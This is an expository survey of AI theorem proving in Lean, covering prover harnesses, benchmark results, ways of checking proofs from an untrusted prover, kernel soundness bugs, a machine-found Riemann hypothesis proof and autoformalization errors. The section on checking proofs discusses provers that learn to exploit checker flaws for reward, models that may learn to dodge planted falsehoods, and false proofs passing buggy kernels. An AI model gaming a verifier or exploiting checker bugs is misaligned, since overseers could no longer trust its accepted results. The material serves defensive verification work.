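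### General models in a loop with Lean

Later systems took a general-purpose model and surrounded it with a harness, an ordinary program that runs the model's requests and feeds back the results. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EUREKA*, describe a public proving service that works in this way. It runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, without any further training. Its loop is:

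1. The harness sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far.
2. The model reasons and then asks for something. It can read files, search Mathlib, edit the proof, or have Lean test up to 32 candidate steps at once.
3. The harness does what the model asked, adds the result to the conversation and goes back to the start.
4. When the model submits a proof, a separate program confirms that the theorem is unchanged and replays the proof in Lean's kernel.
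5. If the run stops before any proof has passed this check, the harness opens a fresh conversation and gives the model the saved file, its own notes and any report from the checking program.

The model can also start up to eight helpers, each with its own copy of the file, but it used them in only 8% of the successful searches. It mostly tested small steps directly in Lean. Lean took about 9% of the running time, and the model's own writing took 86%.

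Two other systems use similar loops and come with more systematic experiments. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) presents AxProverBase, a baseline in which the model writes a complete new proof after every round of errors. In *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), the model edits one file over many turns, and Lean compiles the file after each edit. After a rejected submission, or when the turns run out, a second call to a language model summarizes the history, and the work continues from that summary.

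### PutnamBench from 2025 to 2026

The table below gives PutnamBench results from a comparison that Ganguly and colleagues compiled in November 2026. The benchmark now has 672 problems.

| System | Weights | Problems solved | Attempts allowed | Reported cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | open | 12.8% | 184 | – |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | open | 41.5% | 118 | – |
| AxProverBase | closed | 54.3% | 1 | $12.60 |
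| Hilbert | closed | 68.8% | 1,840 | $244 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | closed | 86.5% | – | $300 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | open | 87.5% | 8 | $4 |
| EUREKA | open | 99.7% | restarts allowed | $0.17 |
| NEAR AI | open | 100% | – | $0.17 |
| Forall | closed | 100% | – | $3.52 |
| Humanfia | closed | 100% | – | $44.50 |
| Aleph Prover | closed | 100% | – | $74 |

For comparison, Requena and colleagues put AlphaProof at 56%, presumably with its largest budget of 500 TPU-days per problem.

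The attempts in the table differ greatly in length. One attempt by Goedel-Prover-V2 is a proof and at most two repairs, whereas AxProverBase may revise its proof 50 times, and a single EUREKA run may last 10,000 turns. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), warns against treating results as interchangeable when budgets, libraries and units of evaluation differ. Some of the inputs also differed; NEAR AI, for example, repaired two of the formal statements. None of this could account for a rise from 12.8% to nearly 100%, but it makes small differences in the table hard to interpret.

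EUREKA ran on a publicly funded supercomputer, so its average cost of 17 cents is an estimate based on DeepSeek's off-peak token prices. The estimate includes failed runs. Nearly all the tokens were earlier parts of the conversation that the model reread from a cache, at a fiftieth of the normal input price. If cached tokens cost ten times as much, the average would be 45 cents. NEAR AI also reported 17 cents, but at older prices, and its runs would cost 49 cents at the rates Ganguly and colleagues used. By all these estimates, proving a hard undergraduate problem now costs well under a dollar.

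At that price, an agent could afford to look for proofs about hundreds of candidate actions and choose the best one for which it finds a proof, but it might have to wait. EUREKA solved only a quarter of the PutnamBench problems within 30 minutes. Its median proof took 59 minutes, and the slowest 1% took more than nine hours.

### What restarts added

Ganguly and colleagues tested EUREKA on 2,012 entries from eight benchmarks, whose subjects include Olympiad problems, graduate-level stochastic processes and program verification. The first run proved 1,679 entries, or 83.4%. A second run added 158, a third added 33, and further runs, up to an eighth, added 26, bringing the total to 94.2%. On PutnamBench, the later runs raised the share proved from 85.7% to 99.7%.

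Restarts may help simply because they allow more computation, but the recorded runs suggest another reason. On mathematics problems, the model's reasoning per turn rose until about a third of the way through a run, then fell to a fifth of its peak as the model moved from planning to testing small variations in Lean. A new conversation may bring back the planning while keeping the finished parts of the proof. Ganguly and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits an experiment with h1 in which conversations of intermediate length worked best. On 100 PutnamBench problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 when the harness condensed its history after every turn, 72 when it did so after ten turns, and 60 after 200.

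The 116 entries that EUREKA never proved made up 6% of the test and 27% of the cost. The harness also told the model that every statement was provable and that it should keep going until it had a proof. An agent could not honestly tell its prover this, because many of the statements it wanted to prove would be false. The agent would need either a limit on each search or a good way of finding disproofs.

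### Which parts of the loop matter

Requena and colleagues added components to their agent one at a time and tested it on the same 100 problems, using Claude Opus 4.5. On their own, the general models they tested solved only around 5% of the problems, even with 20 independent attempts. Showing the model its last proof and Lean's errors gave the largest gain. A longer memory gave the second largest, and it worked best when the model kept its own notes, which led to 7% more proofs than a record of the last five attempts and cost a fifth less. Tools for searching Mathlib and the web helped least.

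Search mattered more in h1 than in AxProverBase. Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 of the 100 problems with h1's search tools and the ability to test fragments of Lean, and 49 without them. Any one of the search tools recovered most of the loss, so the model seems to need some way to look things up, but not a particular tool. The most likely reason for the difference is that AxProverBase allows one round of searches before each complete proof, while h1 lets the model search, try what it has found and search again.

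A low proof rate may reflect a poor connection to Lean as much as a lack of mathematical ability. Requena and colleagues found that Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models, and that 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors came from importing library files incorrectly. That mistake can't happen in h1, because the file already imports all of Mathlib. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash in both systems with a limit of $20 per problem, and it solved 18 of the 100 problems with AxProverBase and 69 with h1.

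Persistence also matters. Claude Code, a general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, solved 63 of the 100 problems in FATE-X, a set of algebra problems at or beyond the level of PhD qualifying exams. With h1's prompt and Lean tools, it solved 73. The same model solved 83 in h1 itself, partly because h1 does not let the model stop early. A coding agent can give up after a rejection, but h1 starts another round until the money runs out.

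More elaborate designs added little. Goedel-Architect plans a set of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, four attempts per problem and informal proofs to start from, it solved 597 PutnamBench problems at $1.47 each. In h1, the same model solved 598 with one long attempt per problem, at an estimated $1.08 each. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with designed workflows on 707 problems and found only two that a workflow could solve and h1 could not with the models they tried. This is good evidence that a simple loop is enough for theorems that fit in one file. Moalla and colleagues note that much larger projects need many files and probably many agents working in parallel.

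### Whether training on Lean still helps

The specialist provers of 2025 fell behind quickly. Requena and colleagues list Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at zero on FATE-X after 64 attempts per problem, while AxProverBase solved 24% with a model not tuned for the task. Seed-Prover 1.5, a trained prover with a much larger budget, solved 33%. Then DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, reached 43% in h1, compared with a published 34% for the specialist Leanstral 1.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90%.

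These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, since the models also differ in size, age and budget. A fair test would train a copy of one model on Lean proofs and run the original and the copy in the same loop. It would also need to account for what the general models had already learned. When Ganguly and colleagues say that EUREKA has no task-specific training, they mean that they added none. DeepSeek has built its own Lean provers and may well have used formal proofs to train its general models.

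General models have a practical advantage even if specialist training still helps. Lean and Mathlib change constantly, and a model that relies on what it learned from an older version keeps making obsolete calls. A general model can search the current library and correct its mistakes. This matters for an agent because nobody has enough formal claims about actions to train a specialist. If a general model can prove theorems in a new field after reading the field's definitions and Lean's error messages, the agent may not need a specialist. It would still need the definitions, and EUREKA did noticeably worse on problems about stochastic processes when Mathlib lacked the relevant definitions.

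### The 2025 and 2026 Olympiads

AlphaProof solved three of the six IMO problems in 2024. By 2026 several systems could prove all six from formal statements that people had prepared. The table combines results from EUREKA's comparison with those Moalla and colleagues list for h1 and Humanfia. A dash means they list no figure.

| System | Model | IMO 2025 | IMO 2026 | Cost per 2026 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
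| EUREKA | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open) | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | $2.56 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | its own (closed) | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| Goedel-Architect | open and closed models | 4 of 6 | – | – |
| h1 | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | – | 6 of 6 | $8.07 |
| Humanfia | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | – | 6 of 6 | $21.23 |
| h1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | – | 6 of 6 | $54.37 |
| HOA | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| EasyProver | Fable 5 (closed) | – | 6 of 6 | – |
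| AxiomProver | undisclosed | – | 6 of 6 | – |

EUREKA missed Problem 6 at the 2025 Olympiad, a combinatorics problem about tiling a grid, and Problem 3 at the 2026 Olympiad. It also depended heavily on restarts. Its first recorded runs proved 5 of the 24 problems across the two Olympiads and the 2025 Putnam, and it eventually proved 22. The closed systems were ahead by one problem in 2026. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 cost about three times as much per problem as running EUREKA, which is a small premium if an agent needs the proof that EUREKA missed.

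### Familiar problems and short solutions

PutnamBench's problems date back to 1962, and their solutions are widely available online. A language model may have been trained on these solutions, in which case it only needs to translate a memorized argument into Lean. AxProverBase could even search the web for proof strategies. Requena and colleagues allowed this because they wanted to test whether the agent could write working Lean, which they regard as the main difficulty. Their single-attempt results support this view, since any solutions the models had memorized helped little without feedback from Lean. But a memorized solution probably helps a great deal when a model can keep revising its proof.

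The 2026 Olympiad is a cleaner test because GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the contest in July, so its training could not have included the problems. It proved all six in the h1 harness. GPT-5.2, which also came out before the solutions to the 2025 Putnam, proved all twelve problems from that competition in the same harness, for $565 in total. Memorised solutions therefore can't explain the success of the best systems on new problems. Memorisation might still account for part of the scores on old problems, and Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much.

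EUREKA's Olympiad results are weaker evidence on this point. The paper presenting DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dates from September 2026, two months after the contest, so the model's training data might include the problems. The team also did its Olympiad runs before it started logging which model it used, and the history of one 2026 problem includes a run with another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Six problems are also a small sample. New Olympiad problems tend to resemble old ones in style and method, so a model trained on thousands of old ones is well prepared.

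Competition organisers choose problems with short solutions, because contestants have to find them in a few hours. This limits the evidence from new problems as much as from old ones. The formal proofs are longer but still manageable. EUREKA added a median of 187 lines to prove a PutnamBench problem and 479 for an Olympiad problem. Systems have proved a smaller share of theorems chosen for other reasons. On FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at PhD qualifying exam level, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 14 in h1, at an average of $26 each.

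Nobody selects an agent's target statements in this way. Some will be false, and some true ones may have no proof of a practical length. Others could have long but routine proofs, with many cases and no clever idea, which would suit a machine better than Olympiad problems do. The proof rate on competition problems doesn't measure how common each kind would be.

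## Checking proofs from an untrusted prover

A prover that solves nearly every PutnamBench problem is useful to a cautious agent only if the agent can tell real proofs from fake ones. The agent's safety depends on the program that checks the proof and on how people run it. Lean's users faced the same problem in 2026, when language models began to write proofs too long for anyone to read. They found bugs in their proof checkers and built better checkers. In November, they verified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day.

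### Replaying a proof

Checking a proof is simpler than finding one because a finished proof names every step. Take the earlier proof that *a* = *d*, whose proof term is `Eq.trans hab (Eq.trans hbc hcd)`. A prover has to choose `Eq.trans` from hundreds of thousands of theorems, but the kernel only has to look it up. `Eq.trans` turns proofs of *x* = *y* and *y* = *z* into a proof of *x* = *z*. The kernel then looks up `hbc` and `hcd`, which prove *b* = *c* and *c* = *d*, and confirms that the middle terms match, so the inner expression proves *b* = *d*. Applying the same rule to `hab` and this result gives *a* = *d*, which the kernel compares with the statement.

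The work of checking a proof mostly grows with its length, however hard the proof was to find. But even a very short proof can make the kernel carry out a long calculation. *Par for the Proof* (Rao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes three proofs in a physics library that were 4 to 12 tokens long, where nearly all the work of checking them came from such calculations.

### What the kernel's acceptance leaves open

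The kernel checks a proof only against the statement, definitions and axioms it receives. If the prover is untrusted, four other things have to hold:

1. The proved statement is the one the user posed.
2. The definitions behind the statement are unchanged. A new definition of "prime" somewhere in a large file could make a hard theorem easy without altering its wording.
3. The proof uses only axioms that the user accepts. Lean takes axioms as given, so a prover that can add axioms could simply add the theorem.
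4. The check runs in isolation. A Lean file is a program, and compiling it runs code that could delete files or tamper with the checker.

In 2025, one of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published solutions turned out to contain an unfinished step that Lean's front end, which reads the file and runs the tactics, had failed to catch. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a forum thread opened by GasStationManager (2025), the researcher Jason Rute said that DeepSeek had trusted the front end too much. He explained that if Lean drops a theorem, the kernel reports no errors because it has nothing to check. He wanted every check to include a list of the axioms used and a comparison of the theorems before and after.

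SafeVerify, a tool by the same GasStationManager, does both. It compares a compiled reference file, in which `sorry` stands in for each proof, with the prover's compiled submission. It checks that the submission keeps every statement and definition from the reference file unchanged, proves each statement completely, and uses no forbidden axioms. When GasStationManager ran it on Kimina-Prover's miniF2F solutions, it flagged 11 that used `native_decide`, a shortcut that trusts the output of compiled code, and passed the rest.

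Comparator, which Lean's developers recommend for possibly dishonest proofs, works on the same principle with more protection. The user writes a challenge file containing the statements. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the machine, and exports the proof as data with no code to run. It then compares the statements and the definitions they depend on with those in the challenge, checks the axioms, and passes the exported proof to one or more kernels.

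GasStationManager raised a problem about training that better tools do not remove. A prover rewarded for every accepted proof will learn to exploit any flaw it finds in the checker, and nobody will be notified. One remedy is to include known falsehoods among the training problems, since an accepted "proof" of one reveals a flaw. But if developers discard the models they catch this way, they may end up with models that avoid the planted falsehoods. A prover can also exploit a flaw without intending to cheat. Rute thought that DeepSeek's model might have mistaken its faulty step for legitimate reasoning.

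### Bugs in the kernel

These defences assume that the kernel is correct. In July 2026, people using AI found two bugs in Lean's kernel that let it accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's release notes (2026) for the 22 July version explain that a malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already cheat in cruder ways, and the bug did not affect Comparator.

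The other bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly applying a simple procedure to a number. De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July. The kernel had failed to check some of the parameters in a certain kind of recursive data type. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour and released it the same day. According to Lean's notes for that release, the bug could also let a false proof pass Comparator.

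Kumar's disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug, which its developers had since fixed. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compared the second checker to a spare car that also fails to start. He also thinks that Lean puts too much into its kernel. De Moura replies that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs and an outdated checker. This is a good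 argument about accidental errors, because two unrelated faults rarely coincide, but it is weaker against an untrusted prover, which can search for a proof that triggers both.

Trusting compiled code adds a further risk. The security firm Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a piece of text that was empty in Lean's ordinary evaluator but not in the compiled code. This contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Developers merged a fix for the underlying memory fault about three hours after the report, and the remaining mismatch took five days to fix. An axiom check exposes such proofs, because Lean treats trust in the compiler as an extra axiom.

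### Kernels that come with a proof

In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls that soundness bugs were rare until AI models became good at finding them. He had long thought that the real solution was a checker that had itself been proved correct. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to, but he still spent much of his leave that summer building such a checker.

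The result was con-leche, a kernel written in Lean. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof establishes that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there is a model of all of them in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one. It is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

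The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The guarantee also covers con-leche's source code but not the compiler. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed. There is some circularity because Lean's official kernel checked the original consistency proof, but a kernel bug would matter only if that proof had exploited it.

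### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, but no accompanying paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as 175,187 Lean files with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

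In a short note, Alpöge explains what he and Claude each contributed. He set the direction. The model for the argument was Stepanov's proof of a similar hypothesis over function fields, which relies on zeros of high multiplicity (zeros that count several times, as *x* = 0 does for *x*³). Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a toy problem, and he found a setting in the real problem where the same combination might work. This led them to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, an advanced construction from number theory. Claude suggested making the chain about √X steps long for a sum over the primes up to X.

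By the end, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me". He admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics. The work ran from 6 October to 16 November. A written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and he decided it would be wrong to publish something so unreadable. When the Lean files came out, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. People had to judge it almost entirely by checking it, much as an agent would have to judge a proof from its proposer.

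Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained how to do this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes his four questions: whether the Lean statement means the same as the original theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the right theorem, and whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. Checking that the code compiles can be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he withheld judgement until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB.

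The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (21 November 2026) reported that the proof had passed all four tests.

Stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean took almost no new work, because Mathlib already had a definition that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It requires every complex zero *s* of the zeta function, except the trivial zeros and the point *s* = 1, to have real part ½. Maier mentions that the new proof, combined with an older formalization, also yields Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This supports reading the definition as intended, because the inequality's meaning does not depend on how Mathlib defines the zeta function.

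Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained identical exports of the proof. To confirm that the code proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a separate file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib. Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly in both Comparator and a matching tool in con-leche. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official versions byte for byte, which rules out altered definitions. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

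Several kernels then checked the proof itself. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who ran his checks with Claude Code, recorded these results on the day of the release:

| Kernel | What it checked | Result by 22:05 UTC on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | all 175,187 compiled files | accepted |
| lean4lean | all 175,187 compiled files | accepted |
| nanoda | the exported proof | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
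| con-leche | the exported proof | accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Lean's official kernel | the exported proof | still running on a single thread |

The export is 61.6 GB. Repeating the full Comparator run requires about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space, though con-leche needs only about 50 GB of memory. Con-ron also accepted the proof within two days of the release.

Some checkers did not accept the proof at first, even though it was correct. Lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with the latest Lean release declined the proof because they did not support one of its data types, and the bundled lean4lean could not read the older library that the proof used. Sutherland had to build newer or matching versions. People could see that these were not rejections, but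 an agent that required every bundled checker to accept the proof would have rejected a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument quickly. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, some of his colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Comparator ran six kernels on it in a total of five hours, and all six accepted it. His computing cluster did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

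Some of the reduction comes from layout. Sernau's team also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines, 57 times shorter than the original. Even so, the original 17 million lines were far more than the theorem needed. Both the first proof a search finds and the 76,000-line version give only an upper limit on the length needed, since a shorter proof may exist.

Similar cuts are often possible in smaller proofs. Rao and colleagues gave an AI agent 60 existing Lean proofs to shorten, with a budget of up to $3 per proof. On average, the proofs became 80% shorter and took Lean 83% less computation to process. Ten PutnamBench proofs shrank from 27,324 tokens in total to 874. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a larger AI-written proof, about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, that went from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

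Some of the excess comes from repetition. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, calculated how much shorter proofs could be if each repeated piece were proved once and reused. AI-written proofs, mostly from OpenAI, achieved 31% of the possible saving, compared with 73% for Mathlib. Among proofs that did not call automated tactics, the difference was smaller (55% against 86%), so some of the repetition comes from older automation.

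For the provability gap, this means that a claim whose first proof is too long to check may still have a usable proof. These results don't show that an agent could find the shorter proof directly, because Sernau's team started from a complete proof, and Rao and colleagues' agent could test each cut against a proof that already worked. An agent with a deadline would have to finish the long search before it could start shortening the proof.

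### What an agent could take over

The designers of an agent that acts only on proof could copy most of this procedure. They could keep the definition of EU, the fallback policy and the form of the target theorem in a reference file that the proposer cannot change. The agent would accept proofs only as exported data, check the statement and axioms as Comparator does, and run the kernels on an isolated machine. This would be quick for proofs of ordinary length. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, Lean typically tested a candidate in under six seconds.

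The agent would also need a rule for combining the kernels' results. Requiring all of them to accept gives the most protection against bugs but widens the gap whenever one kernel can't process a valid proof. A more sensible rule might require acceptance by a verified kernel and at least one unrelated kernel, reject the proof if any kernel rejects it, and ignore kernels that can't process it. Errors would do more harm with an agent than with mathematicians, who can withdraw a theorem when someone finds a bug, because the agent may already have done something irreversible even if the bug is fixed within an hour.

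The vetted statement is the hardest part to copy. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that after the kernel checks the proof, a human must still check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, and that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because its definition was already in Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom's AI proved in Lean, is much harder to vet. Buzzard writes in his Xena post that it depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and that he has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

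A target theorem would look more like the classification, because EU would rest on many definitions that nobody has vetted yet. But only the observation and the action change from one decision to the next, so experts could vet the definitions once and the agent could reuse them until someone revised the model.

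## Translating claims into formal statements

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, most claims have no vetted statement in Mathlib. Somebody has to write the formal statement first, and language models now do much of this work through autoformalization, the machine translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. The best models of late 2026 get most textbook statements right. Their remaining mistakes are misformalizations, formal statements that do not mean what their authors intended.

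### Statements, proofs and definitions

The word autoformalization covers several tasks, and a mistake has different consequences in each. When a model translates a proof, the statement is already in Lean and the kernel catches any faulty step. When it translates a statement, the kernel can't check the result against the original. Jiang and colleagues treat translating statements as a specification task, since the output has to preserve the intended mathematics as well as compile. If a statement mentions objects that Mathlib lacks, somebody has to define them, and a mistake in a definition changes the meaning of every statement that uses it.

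A project on sphere packing involved all of these tasks. Its main theorem is that no arrangement of equal, non-overlapping balls in eight dimensions is denser than one called the E8 packing. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, give the Lean statement, which fits on one line:

`SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density`

The proof takes tens of thousands of lines, and the kernel checks all of them. But the meaning of the one-line theorem statement depends on a few short definitions. One sets each ball's radius to half the minimum distance between centres. If it had mistakenly used the full distance, the balls could overlap and the theorem would no longer be about packing.

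### A wrong translation with a valid proof

Suppose someone claims that *n*² − 4*n* + 3 is never negative when *n* is a natural number. This is false, because *n* = 2 gives −1. A natural-looking translation, with a proof, is:

```
example (n : Nat) : n ^ 2 - 4 * n + 3 ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The kernel accepts the proof after `:=`, which uses the fact that every natural number is at least zero. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero. For *n* = 2, Lean computes 4 − 8 as 0, adds 3 and gets 3.

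The translation should have used integers. Lean can then prove that the claim is false:

```
example : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, (n : Int) ^ 2 - 4 * n + 3 ≥ 0 := by
  intro h
  have h2 := h 2
  norm_num at h2
```

This proof assumes the claim, applies it to *n* = 2, and leaves the arithmetic to the tactic `norm_num`, which finds the contradiction.

Lean has many such conventions because its functions must return a value for every input. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) notes that division by zero gives zero, as does the real square root of −1. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of 3/2, which equals 1 if the numbers are typed as natural numbers.

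Other mistakes turn a true claim into a false one. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation of the claim that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. The claim assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but the translation left this out. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation, but it doesn't contain the identity.

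For an agent that acts only on proof, a mistake like the matrix one widens the provability gap, while the subtraction mistake could lead it to take bad actions. If the agent's model computed net benefit as benefit minus cost in natural numbers, the agent could prove that every action at least breaks even.

### Ways to test a translation

The easiest test is to compile the statement. This catches bad syntax and mismatched types, but the faulty translation of *n*² − 4*n* + 3 still compiles.

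Another method is to have a model translate the Lean back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. In the subtraction example, the back-translation could easily match the original sentence and hide the error, because the formula looks the same in both languages. Back-translation can also introduce errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that formalizes students' proofs step by step and translates the results back into ordinary language. Experts judged 40 of 1,155 steps unfaithful, and back-translation contributed to four of those 40.

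If a trusted formal version already exists, a prover can try to show that a new translation is equivalent to it. BEq, one such method, looks for a Lean proof of each version from the other. Any two true theorems trivially imply each other, so BEq also checks that each proof uses the other statement. A success is strong evidence that the versions are equivalent, but a failure is only weak evidence that they differ. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues ran BEq on 183 pairs of translations that their AI judges had accepted. It certified all 46 pairs that differed only superficially, but just 67 of the 137 that expressed the claim in different ways. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) criticizes BEq for rejecting correct translations and instead tests a translation against a set of auxiliary theorems. This allows for different wordings, but someone has to choose theorems that pin down the meaning.

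A program can also try to refute the translation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built checkers that search for counterexamples and for contradictory assumptions, which would make any conclusion provable. They ran the checkers on 13 versions of five well-known benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and found 398 defects that Lean could confirm. The versions share many problems, so this number doesn't give an error rate. A search for counterexamples would miss the error in the subtraction example, because the Lean statement is true, but another of their checkers flags any subtraction of natural numbers that it can't prove safe.

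Expert review is the most trusted test, but it misses errors. Mathematicians at Imperial College London and their colleagues spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They reviewed each statement in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50. Older collections have similar problems. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) repaired about 15 errors in the 244 test problems of miniF2F and about 20 in the 149 problems of FIMO, another Olympiad collection. One problem asked for all solutions of an inequality, but the old Lean version only required a proof that every solution lies in a certain range, not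 that everything in the range is a solution.

Reviewers can check what a theorem states by reading only part of a project. Yanahama and Sannai's tool starts from the theorem's statement and collects the definitions it uses, then whatever those definitions depend on. It leaves out anything that appears only in a proof, and it treats Mathlib as trusted. For the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, this cut the items to review from 227 to 14. The average reduction was only 27% for a cryptography project that consisted largely of its own definitions. An agent's model of its environment would probably resemble the cryptography project.

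### How often translations are right

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues tested models on translating 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. This rule matched the majority view of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 randomly chosen cases. Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other in 76% to 91% of cases, which is similar to the rule's rate of agreement with the majority.

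| System | Compiled | Accepted | Rejected by the judges and wrong on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, one attempt | 28.6% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

All figures are shares of the 227 statements. People reviewed the rejected translations produced by GPT-5.2 with tools. Two newer AI models reviewed those from the other systems, except for the two newest translators, where GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

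Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 more than any other tool, but they also caused most of its misformalizations. With them, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number the judges accepted rose from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but were rejected by the judges also rose, from 9 to 76. A model that keeps changing a statement until it compiles can change the statement's meaning.

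*LeanSide* reports the same problem, more often with incorrect claims. Experts judged 22 of 117 incorrect student steps to be unfaithfully translated, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose so that the dimensions of two matrices no longer matched, and the system corrected it because the Lean version wouldn't compile otherwise. An agent needs accurate translations of false claims most of all, because if a translator quietly turns a false claim about an action into a true one, a good prover will prove it.

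Being good at proving theorems did not make models good at translating claims into formal statements. Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover, two models trained to write Lean proofs, had only 4.6% to 6.2% of their translations accepted, partly because they often started on a proof instead of writing the statement.

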